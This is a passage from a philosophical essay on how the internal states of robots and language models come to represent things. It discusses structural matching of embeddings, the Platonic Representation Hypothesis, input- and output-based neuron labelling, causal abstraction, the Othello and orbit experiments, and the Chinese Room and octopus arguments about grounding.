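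One argument concerns sentences that bring about what they describe. Suppose that President Barack Obama tells Hillary Clinton, "I hereby appoint you Secretary of State," and that, as Phillips assumes, he doesn't need approval by Congress. On a shuffled interpretation, the whole sentence is true in the same circumstances as before, but "I" refers to somebody or something else, such as a passer-by in Ohio. Phillips argues that an appointment succeeds only if "I" refers to the person making it. The passer-by has no power to appoint anyone, so the appointment fails.

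On the shuffled interpretation, people hardly ever manage to promise, resign or declare war with such a sentence, and they have many false beliefs about what they have promised and to whom. On the usual interpretation, they are much more reasonable. Phillips considers this a kind of value, even though people would behave exactly the same on either interpretation.

Phillips considers a more thorough shuffle that also changes which utterances count as promises or appointments. Many interpretations would again fit equally well, so Phillips still needs value to help decide between them. One might doubt that an interpretation can be correct because it would be better if it were, since if words did have shuffled meanings, we would simply be less reasonable than we think.

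The larger limitation, for our purposes, is that the argument about promises assumes people's beliefs and desires already have content and uses that content to work out what their words mean. K is an internal state, not a word in a public language, and the robot has made no promises. Phillips offers a way to go from thoughts to words, but we still need an account of how the robot's thoughts get their content.

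### When a network fits in only one way

Putnam's shuffle works because it changes the meaning of every symbol at once. The robot accepts that a is H to b, that a is H to c and that b is H to c. If we instead hold the meaning of H fixed as "is heavier than", only one of the six possible assignments of the three labels makes all of this true. In that assignment, a stands for the nugget, b for the slate and c for the pebble.

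This depends on the relation. Suppose H instead means "lies next to" and the stones lie in a row. If the robot has stored only that b is next to both a and c, we can swap a and c without changing anything. If the stones lie in a triangle, each is next to the other two, and we can assign the labels however we like.

| Relation that we hold fixed | Assignments that fit | Share of the six ruled out |
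|---|---|---|
| is heavier than | 1 | 5/6 |
| lies next to, in a row | 2 | 2/3 |
| lies next to, in a triangle | 6 | none |

The number of assignments that fit depends on the relation's symmetries, which are rearrangements of the stones that leave the relation exactly as it was, like swapping the two ends of the row. Given one assignment that fits, each symmetry produces another. A network with no symmetries can therefore fit a given set of relations in only one way, but even a large network fits in several ways if it is symmetrical.

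So structure alone can sometimes identify the parts of a network, but only after something has settled which relations in the world to compare the network with. Putnam's argument, like Newman's objection to Russell, is about how that gets settled. In the experiments below, researchers choose the relations in advance and then examine how many ways of matching the network to them remain.

### Matching two systems by their internal relations

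The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky tried this with simulated concepts in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (2002). They gave a program two sets of concepts, such as those of two people, with information only about how similar the concepts within each set were to one another. Its task was to match the concepts in one set with those in the other. It strengthened a possible pair if other likely pairs were consistent with it, and weakened pairs that competed for the same concept.

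This was often enough to find the right pairs. Larger sets were generally easier to match, as long as the similarities in the two sets didn't differ too much, because each concept had more relations to identify it. This gives some support to holists such as Wang. Goldstone and Rogosky also found that internal relations and outside information worked especially well together. If two concepts were already matched, the program could use that pair to match others, as with Sloman's tethers.

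Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, used real networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig measured how similar the incoming weights were for every two output neurons, which gave a ten-by-ten table for each network, and then averaged the tables of five networks with known labels. Next, Lässig shuffled the output neurons of other networks and tried all 3,628,800 possible orders to find the one whose table was closest to the average.

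For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, this method identified every output neuron correctly. For networks with standard training, it identified 38%, and for untrained networks 12%, where guessing would get 10%. Lässig also repeated the test on smaller groups of neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons, the method inevitably did no better than chance, because the first neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Accuracy relative to chance improved steadily as the group grew.

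Lässig measured ambiguity as the uncertainty about a neuron's meaning that remains once we know the network's structure:

ambiguity = H(I | R)

I is the interpretation, R is the representation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. (This H is unrelated to the robot's relation.) If all ten digits are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the structure narrows the options to two equally likely digits, the entropy is 1 bit, so the structure has removed 1 − 1/3.32, or about 70%, of the ambiguity. In the experiment, the structure removed all of the ambiguity for the dropout networks and at least 12% for the standard ones.

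Lässig actually calculated H(I | R, C), where C is the context. Someone identifying the neurons knows in advance that they stand for digits and has five labelled networks to compare them with. If we switched the labels "3" and "8" in those five networks, the method would work just as well but would label every 3-neuron an 8-neuron. This is because the method matches corresponding neurons across networks and takes the digits from the labels.

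Lässig responds that structure also contains information about the context. Another program classified dropout networks, from their weights alone, as trained on either digits or items of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy. But that program had also been trained on labelled examples, and it only had to choose between two possibilities. It would be a much bigger step to work out that a network is about digits from its weights alone, with no labelled networks, and none of these experiments tested whether this can be done.

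The standard networks recognised digits about as well as the dropout ones, which is another reason to doubt that the structure gives the neurons their meaning. If an output neuron stood for 3 only because of its place among the others, it should do so much less definitely in the standard networks. It seems more natural to say that the neuron stands for 3 equally in both, because training rewarded it for responding to 3s, and that the structure is just better evidence of this in the dropout networks. If so, there is a fact about what the neuron stands for even where the structure leaves it ambiguous.

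Lässig also tried to recover where each of the 784 input neurons was in the image. A program predicted their distance from the centre well, with an R² of up to 0.84. But distance doesn't identify the pixel, because a pixel's mirror images are equally far from the centre, so at least four pixels share any given distance.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues matched much larger systems in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They learned to translate embeddings, the vectors that language models produce for pieces of text, from one model to another without seeing both models' vectors for the same text. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In the best cases, the method paired more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without a mistake.

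In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers attempted something harder, matching pictures to words without any examples of a picture with its name. They took vectors for image categories from a vision model and vectors for the categories' names from a language model, then looked for the pairing that made the distances among the images agree best with the distances among the names. This worked for many small groups of categories. But they also developed a way to select groups for which a match was likely, so the results don't show that the method would work for any group.

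These results make it harder to dismiss a model's internal structure as an accident of its design. They also show that structure can remove much of the ambiguity about which parts of two systems correspond. But both systems learned from text and pictures that people made, and the researchers chose to compare distances within one system to distances within the other. If two models' vectors for "gold" match, we have good reason to think that one is about gold only if we already know that the other is.

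### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that different models are so alike because neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow larger and more capable. Vision models learn from images and language models learn from text, but the images and the text come from the same world. On this view, a sufficiently capable model of either kind will learn to approximate that world's structure.

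For evidence, Huh and colleagues compared how vision models arrange images with how language models arrange the captions of those images. More capable language models tended to have arrangements closer to those of the vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend was an illusion. Larger models can get higher similarity scores even if there is no real similarity, for two reasons:

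- *Width.* A larger model usually produces a longer vector for each input. Some common scores compare two models by how strongly all their numbers vary together. With long vectors and few inputs, such a score is well above zero even for random numbers. The false similarity grows roughly with d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of inputs.
- *Depth.* Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers, and two with 40 have 1,600. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by luck.

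They corrected for both by shuffling. If someone mixes up the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, any similarity that remains must be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues did this many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time, and used the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero. For example, if two models score 0.60 and this threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is

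(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each measure of similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| What the measure compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| overall arrangement (centered kernel alignment) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| overall arrangement (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
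| which inputs are neighbours (mutual nearest neighbours) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

For the last measure, they found the ten images closest to each image in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, and counted how many of those images and captions belonged to the same pairs. The correction made so little difference because the overlap expected by chance was 10/1,023, or about 1%, however long the vectors were.

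Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this a refinement, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. They also write that the trend in the overall arrangement disappears. That seems slightly too strong, since the correlation is still around 0.4, but the trend is clearly much weaker than it looked.

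*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement by arranging standards of alignment in a lattice, with the most demanding at the top. The Platonic hypothesis is about agreement at the top, but its evidence comes from shared neighbours, a standard near the bottom.

A looser standard usually leaves more ways to match two systems. Suppose four stones lie along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 13 centimetres. No two pairs of stones are the same distance apart, so if we know all the distances, there is only one way to match the stones to four labels. But suppose we know only which stone is nearest to each. The first two are nearest to each other, and so are the last two. We can swap the stones within either pair, or swap the two pairs, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 matches fit equally well.

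When each of a thousand images has ten neighbours, few such swaps may be left. So the Aristotelian hypothesis is compatible with Schnaus and colleagues' success at matching pictures to words. They selected groups of categories whose distances made a match likely, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement over a fixed set of images grows as models become more capable.

### Why alignment doesn't fix content

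Landau and Keren object to reading either hypothesis as a claim about what models represent. Measures of alignment compare how two models arrange the same inputs. Even perfect alignment could mean only that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar structures because those structures are useful. To show that the models represent reality, researchers would also have to identify the vehicles, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and find out how the rest of the model uses them. Landau and Keren suspect that it may not make sense to ask what a model represents apart from any task.

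This objection seems right. Two robots that both learned from the dealer's labels could have internal states with exactly the same relations, so every measure would show perfect alignment. Both would also grab pyrite. The alignment would show that they treat the stones in the same way, but not whether they both mean "gold" and make the same mistakes, or both mean "gold or pyrite" and make none.

Landau and Keren go further and suggest that the work of Gröger and colleagues shows the disjunction problem causing practical trouble. They say that larger models have more chance correlations with the properties researchers are looking for, so it becomes less clear which activations represent those properties. But Gröger and colleagues measured similarity between models and did not test what any activation represents. The false similarity they found also differs from the disjunction problem. It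 shrinks as researchers add more images and captions, so it comes from a lack of evidence. Giving the two robots another million stones with the dealer's labels could make us more certain that they agree, but we would be no closer to knowing whether pyrite is a mistake for either of them.

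## Reading content out of trained networks

Comparing two networks can show that they have much the same internal structure, but interpretability researchers usually want to know what a particular part of one network represents. They can look at which inputs activate it, or they can alter it and see how the network's output changes. These two methods often produce different labels for the same part. Williams and colleagues ask whether inputs, outputs or something else determines what such a part represents.

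### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

A language model can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use other language models to label them. A feature here is a possible vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction found with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

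Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare the two methods. The usual one starts from inputs:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how strongly each passage activates the feature.
2. Pick out the passages with the highest activations, along with some weaker ones.
3. Ask another language model to describe what these passages have in common.

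The other method starts from outputs:

1. Run the model on some random prompts and record the score it gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Run it again on the same prompts while holding the feature at a high value.
3. Find the tokens whose scores changed most on average.
4. Ask another language model to describe what these tokens have in common.

A variant of the second method takes less computation because it doesn't run the model. It multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results.

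For example, one feature activates most strongly on passages about competition in business and finance, but turning it up makes the model write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business or social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, they turned up the feature while the model under study continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A language model then judged which of the three batches of text fitted the label. Input labels generally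 did better on the first test and output labels on the second, often by as much as 15–30%. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence usually did best.

The researchers also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features. In 41% of cases the labels were similar, and in 23% they combined into a fuller description, as with "trade war". In another 23% the output label was more general, and in 13% the labels had no clear relation.

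An input label is roughly what a simple causal theory would count as the feature's content. An output label describes the feature's effect, which isn't enough to settle its content on Millikan's theory, even though that theory looks at how the rest of the system uses a state. The frog's state causes its tongue to shoot out, but for Millikan it means whatever had to be there for the snap to feed the frog. Likewise, if a feature raises the score of "war", we still have to ask what makes that effect a success. For a model that predicts text, the answer could just be that the next word is "war".

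Input labels also depend on which texts were collected. In some autoencoders, no passage had activated up to 29% of the features, which are called "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output labels to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from one part of the model and 9% of those from another. Often a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough. Dretske's learning period had the same weakness, because it depended on which stones the robot happened to see.

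### One neuron, several concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading one collection of text can be. They searched different collections for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the same BERT model. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as a wartime air battle or a record deal. Those from novels described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

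Someone who had only the Quora questions would probably have called this a song neuron. Someone with all three collections might say it means "song, dated event or thing coming out of a pocket", and a fourth collection could easily add a fourth item. This is the disjunction problem in practice. We could create the same problem with K by testing it first on a box of gold and grey stones, where only gold would switch it on, and then on a box of pyrite and grey stones, where only pyrite would.

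The neuron wasn't unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The annotators also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions, though there was no reason to think BERT used them for anything.

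Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is geometric. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. Some annotators were also quicker than others to see patterns.

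Some of the meaning was stable. In 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, all four collections showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased, which is far more often than expected by chance. So the trouble with neuron 221 seems to be mostly a lack of evidence, and a wider range of text would have shown that the song label was wrong. K's problem is different, because we have already seen every stone that switches it on and still can't tell from those stones whether it means gold or yellow light.

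### Harding's three criteria

Even a label that holds up on every collection might describe information that the model never uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property while the model performs a task:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
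- *Use.* The model uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible for the activations to get the property wrong.

Suppose the property is whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, and the task is to choose between "is" and "are". We can test for information by training a probe to predict the property from the activations. To test for use, we remove that information while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged as far as possible. If the model was using the information, it should now choose the wrong verb more often. To test for misrepresentation, we take a sentence with a singular subject and change the activations to those typical of a plural one. If the model then writes "the key are", it has treated a singular subject as plural.

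The second criterion rules out many cases because, as Wu points out, a system can carry plenty of information about something without having any state that represents it. The third is more controversial. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and so leaves misrepresentation out of its own criteria. It also objects that tying every representation to a task makes claims about representation less general.

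That reply has some merit, because a model can represent a subject correctly and still choose the wrong verb for some other reason. But the test for misrepresentation is useful even if it isn't part of the definition, because putting in the wrong value shows that the model acts as though the property were different, whereas removing the information shows only that the model depends on it.

However, none of the tests determines which property K represents. If we force K on in front of a grey stone, the gripper closes. That result fits both the claim that the robot has mistaken the stone for gold and the claim that it has mistaken the stone for one that reflects yellow light.

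### Content from a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a whole algorithm instead of a single property. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if we can match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables so that changing either has the same effects. This is called causal abstraction, and the condition is

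τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. i is a change that we make inside the network, and ω(i) is the matching change in the algorithm. If we make the change i, run the network and translate the result with τ, the answer has to match what we get by making the change ω(i) and running the algorithm.

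Their example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the last two. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In a small network that implements this algorithm, one unit computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. These two units have the same value only if the first two inputs are equal, so together they correspond to B₁.

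We can test this by giving the network the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0. B₁ is then 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. We then run the network on 1, 0, 1, 0 and copy the values of the two units from this second run into the first. According to the algorithm, B₁ should become 0, which makes it equal to B₂, and the output should change to 1. If the network gives the right output for this swap and all others like it, the two units play the role of B₁.

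On this approach, a state's content depends on the algorithm it helps implement. The two units represent whether the first two inputs are equal, because this causes their values and because the rest of the network uses them accordingly. This approach combines the two methods of labelling and tests whether they are consistent.

But one system can fit several algorithms. Suppose a system stores B₁ and the final answer but has no separate state for B₂. B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ equals the answer, so we can relabel the system's states and describe it as storing B₁ and B₂. Whether it has a state about the last two inputs then depends on which changes to the system we count as basic. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for matching would support too many claims about representation. Williams and colleagues would probably worry less, since they doubt that a network has one true division into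 parts. They recommend choosing a division that suits the researcher's purpose. That may be good advice for engineers, but it makes content depend on an interpreter again.

Reference is a further problem, because the algorithm's inputs are zeros and ones. The two units might be about whether two places are equally bright if the inputs come from four light sensors, or about whether two answers agree if they come from a questionnaire. Causal abstraction can explain how content passes from a network's inputs to its later states, but something else has to connect the inputs to the world.

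If we apply the method to K and require an exact match, it seems to select yellow light, the only candidate that predicts every movement of the gripper.

### Boards that the model never saw

Board games make it easier to test whether a model's states are about a situation, because researchers know every detail of it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a trapped disc changes colour.

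In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves. Probes could decode from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe's output for a square changed, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. By Harding's criteria, this is good evidence that the activations represented the board, because they carried the information, the model used it, and a false value led to matching errors.

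Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe worked much better when it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by whether they were black. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "mine" and "black", but one may describe the model's states better than the other.

More recent work complicates the picture. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what models fall back on when they learn something new. They gave every board position a random value of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and then looked at its answers for other games. If the model thinks in terms of boards, two lists of moves that lead to the same position should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different positions should usually get different ones. On scales where 1 is perfect,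 a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored as follows:

| | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Started from random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict Othello moves therefore gave this transformer no advantage on either measure. After pre-training, the other types of network the researchers tested improved on the first measure but all got worse on the second.

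Vafa and colleagues also trained a model to draw the board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers conclude that the models tend to group positions that allow the same next moves.

So a state in such a model might mean "this square is white" or something closer to "these moves are legal". The 2023 experiments don't clearly distinguish these meanings, because the researchers judged their changes to the board by the effect on legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested that board games were a likely case in which pre-training would produce states about a situation. But a model can predict the next move using only the parts of the situation that affect that move, just as the agents in CoinRun could get their rewards by running to the end of the level.

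The model's states are probably about positions in a game, which are abstract, rather than about a particular physical board. A list of moves fits any board on which someone could play that game, and a computer can generate such lists without a board. This wouldn't trouble Sloman, who held that a symbol refers to a number if the machine uses it as people use numbers. But if the states are about abstract positions, the Othello results are weaker evidence about how a model could refer to a particular piece of gold.

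### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model was given the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect on systems outside the training data, with an R² above 0.9999.

The seventeenth-century astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, from geometric patterns such as the ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a force between two bodies,

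F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had got as far as Newton, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led them to Newton's law every time.

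The comparison may be a little unfair. A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit around a sun, so a record of positions reveals very little about a planet's mass. But the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the comparison model was given the masses. Testing acceleration instead would have avoided this problem. Still, missing masses wouldn't explain why distance was absent from the formulas, since the model could predict distances extremely well. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why such an accurate model failed to develop anything like gravitational force.

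The result shows that accurate prediction isn't enough evidence that a model has internal states that represent the causes of what it predicts. It comes from a small model with one kind of training, so it doesn't show what larger systems can learn.

The model's states could still be about planets, though. Kepler was talking about planets, not just dots of light, even though he didn't have Newton's concept of force. Similarly, a state that tracked where Mars would be next week could represent the position of Mars. The experiment gives us a reason not to label any of the model's states "force", but it doesn't count against the label "position".

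### Neurons with one main job

After results like the one from BERT, many researchers gave up on labelling single neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. Several studies from late 2026 suggest they gave up too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, examines Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted the two directions separately. Roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

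Cammarata calls these numbers rough because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For instance, one neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron has several triggers if one counts its inputs, but its history makes them look like a single function that broadened. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

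In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well short descriptions predict what neurons do in a related model. Given a neuron's description, another language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers could also use descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They defined a neuron's role by what activates it and by what later neurons do with its output, and still found that some neurons had several roles.

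Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) also looked at outputs in an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running activations. They read these vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

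One neuron in a language model fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention that name, and judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings.

The output label avoids the awkward disjunction by naming a word instead of a program and an apostle. This may often happen with language models, because their outputs are words. If we label neurons by what they add to the output, we should expect many of the labels to be about text, so such labels don't show that the neurons represent only text.

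A direction's effects can be ambiguous too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added at four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task on their own but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. So it may be wrong to assign one meaning to a direction without specifying how strongly it is active and what else is active.

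A computation can be complicated even when its neurons are clean. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even with a good label for every neuron, it could be hard to say what thousands of them represent together.

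### What a clean trigger shows

A neuron that reliably responds to one sort of thing across many kinds of text is unlikely to be an arbitrary mixture. It is also a better candidate for a vehicle than BERT's random directions were, especially if later parts of the model depend on it. These are advances since 2021, and they help engineers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

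But a clean trigger doesn't settle what the neuron is supposed to respond to. Yellow light switches K on every time, and nothing else does. If we score labels by how well they predict K over the 1,000 stones, "yellow reflection" gets 100%, "gold or pyrite" gets 99%, and "gold" gets 98%. All three would count as excellent labels by the usual standards, but if we accept the highest-scoring one, the robot never makes a mistake. A researcher who keeps improving a label until it predicts every activation will therefore end up describing the robot's errors as correct uses.

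Looking at how K developed could be more informative. If the engineers had saved the robot's weights throughout training, they could check how K changed after the robot grabbed pyrite. If K became less likely to respond to pyrite, that would be evidence that training was pushing K towards gold, even though K ended up responding to yellow light. Cammarata reports that it has become easier to watch neurons grow during training, so researchers could look for something similar in language models. In pre-training, though, the corrections would depend only on what people write, as with Warsaw and Kraków.

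## What follows for claims that machines understand

Even if researchers labelled every internal state of a chatbot and everyone accepted the labels, people would still argue about whether the chatbot understood what it wrote. Three thought experiments dominate that argument, and each relies on a different premise about meaning.

### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out whatever shapes the rulebook tells him to, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program only does what the man does, so Searle concluded that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality".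 (Intentionality here means being about something.)

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) points out that the argument needs a further premise. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland state it as "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics". Syntax is how symbols combine, and semantics is what they mean. Søgaard treats the premise as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

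The argument also moves from what the man understands to what the symbols are about, and these can differ. Searle considered putting the computer inside a robot, so that some of the symbols came from a camera, and replied that the man still wouldn't understand them. But suppose we give the man K's job. He receives a list of numbers, adds them up as the rulebook says, and, if the total is high enough, pulls a lever that closes the gripper. He doesn't know that stones are involved. That wouldn't matter to a causal theorist, who would still ask what produced the numbers, or to a teleosemanticist, who would ask which grasps the training rewarded. So the Chinese Room is a good argument that following rules isn't enough for understanding, but a weaker one that the symbols aren't about anything.

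Harnad's example is directly about content. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more symbols the learner can't read. Harnad's premise is that no number of links between symbols can connect them to the world.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the idea for language models. In their version, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller's premise is that "learning meaning requires more than form", and the octopus has had access only to the form of the messages.

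Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail in practice. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus couldn't give a useful answer, because it had never seen a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. In their version, the castaways may never notice the switch, and the question is only whether the messages mean anything.

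The story leaves out feedback training, which is important for chatbots. Suppose the castaway builds the catapult, it collapses, and an angry message comes down the cable. The octopus adjusts, and after a hundred such messages its designs mostly work. On Shea's theory, the states in the octopus that led to working catapults could now have the function of tracking how wood and rope behave. The octopus still hasn't seen a coconut, but it now has more to go on than the patterns in other people's conversations. Feedback training can give a language model something similar.

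### Five meanings of "grounded"

People often sum up all three examples by saying that a machine's symbols aren't "grounded". Coelho Mollo and Millière found five uses of that word among philosophers, psychologists and engineers.

| Kind of grounding | What it would connect the word "gold" to |
|---|---|
| referential | gold itself |
| sensorimotor | stored images of gold, or the movements used to pick it up |
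| relational | other words, such as "metal" and "yellow" |
| communicative | what the other person in a conversation takes "gold" to mean |
| epistemic | facts about gold in a database |

Harnad's learner has plenty of relational grounding but no referential grounding. Harnad's sensorimotor solution was to connect symbols to what the senses deliver. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one internal item to another and doesn't explain how the sensory item connects to the world. For example, K's direct link to the camera didn't settle what K means.

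Bender and Koller's octopus raises two of these issues. It has never encountered a coconut, which raises a worry about referential grounding. But Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they call this relation grounding too. An octopus that had lived among coconuts for years might still fail by that standard if it sent messages without intending to communicate anything.

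The man in Searle's Chinese room has the same trouble with reference, but Searle's main point is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and none of the five kinds of grounding is a kind of understanding. None of the three arguments depends on epistemic grounding. The 1970s program MYCIN diagnosed blood infections by consulting stored medical rules, and a chatbot that searches the web has far more facts available, but a sceptic can still ask what connects those rules and facts to blood or bacteria.

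Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding matters for whether a machine's states have content of their own. They allow an exception, important for mathematics, for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

### Søgaard's five positions and his own

Søgaard sorts the views on language models by whether the models have any semantics, whether that semantics is inferential or also referential, and what grounds the reference. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to one another, and referential semantics how they relate to the world. He counts 16 possible combinations, only five of which people have argued for.

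| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | What grounds reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | |
| 2 | yes | no | |
| 3 | yes | yes | internal structure that resembles the world's |
| 4 | yes | yes | chains of communication leading back to things |
| 5 | yes | only in chatbots | feedback from people |
| 6 (Søgaard's own) | yes | yes | internal structure and outside causes |

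He puts Searle and Bender and Koller in position 1, Rapaport in position 2, and Coelho Mollo and Millière in position 5. Putting Coelho Mollo and Millière there is not quite right, because they also argue that pre-training alone may be enough in some areas.

Søgaard argues against position 1 by distinguishing remembering from guessing. Someone completing Shakespeare's line "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" can either remember the next word, "viewest", or guess it. Language models are too small to remember most of their training text, so they have to guess, and good guesses require knowing things such as that a car is a vehicle. He counts a language model as having inferential semantics if it has formed a world model, by which he means a broad network of concepts whose relations people can recognise. This standard is easy to meet, since he says that WordNet, a database of relations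 between English words, can be a world model, and few people would say that WordNet understands cars. Someone who holds position 1 could accept his argument about guessing and reply that a good rulebook would also get the inferences right.

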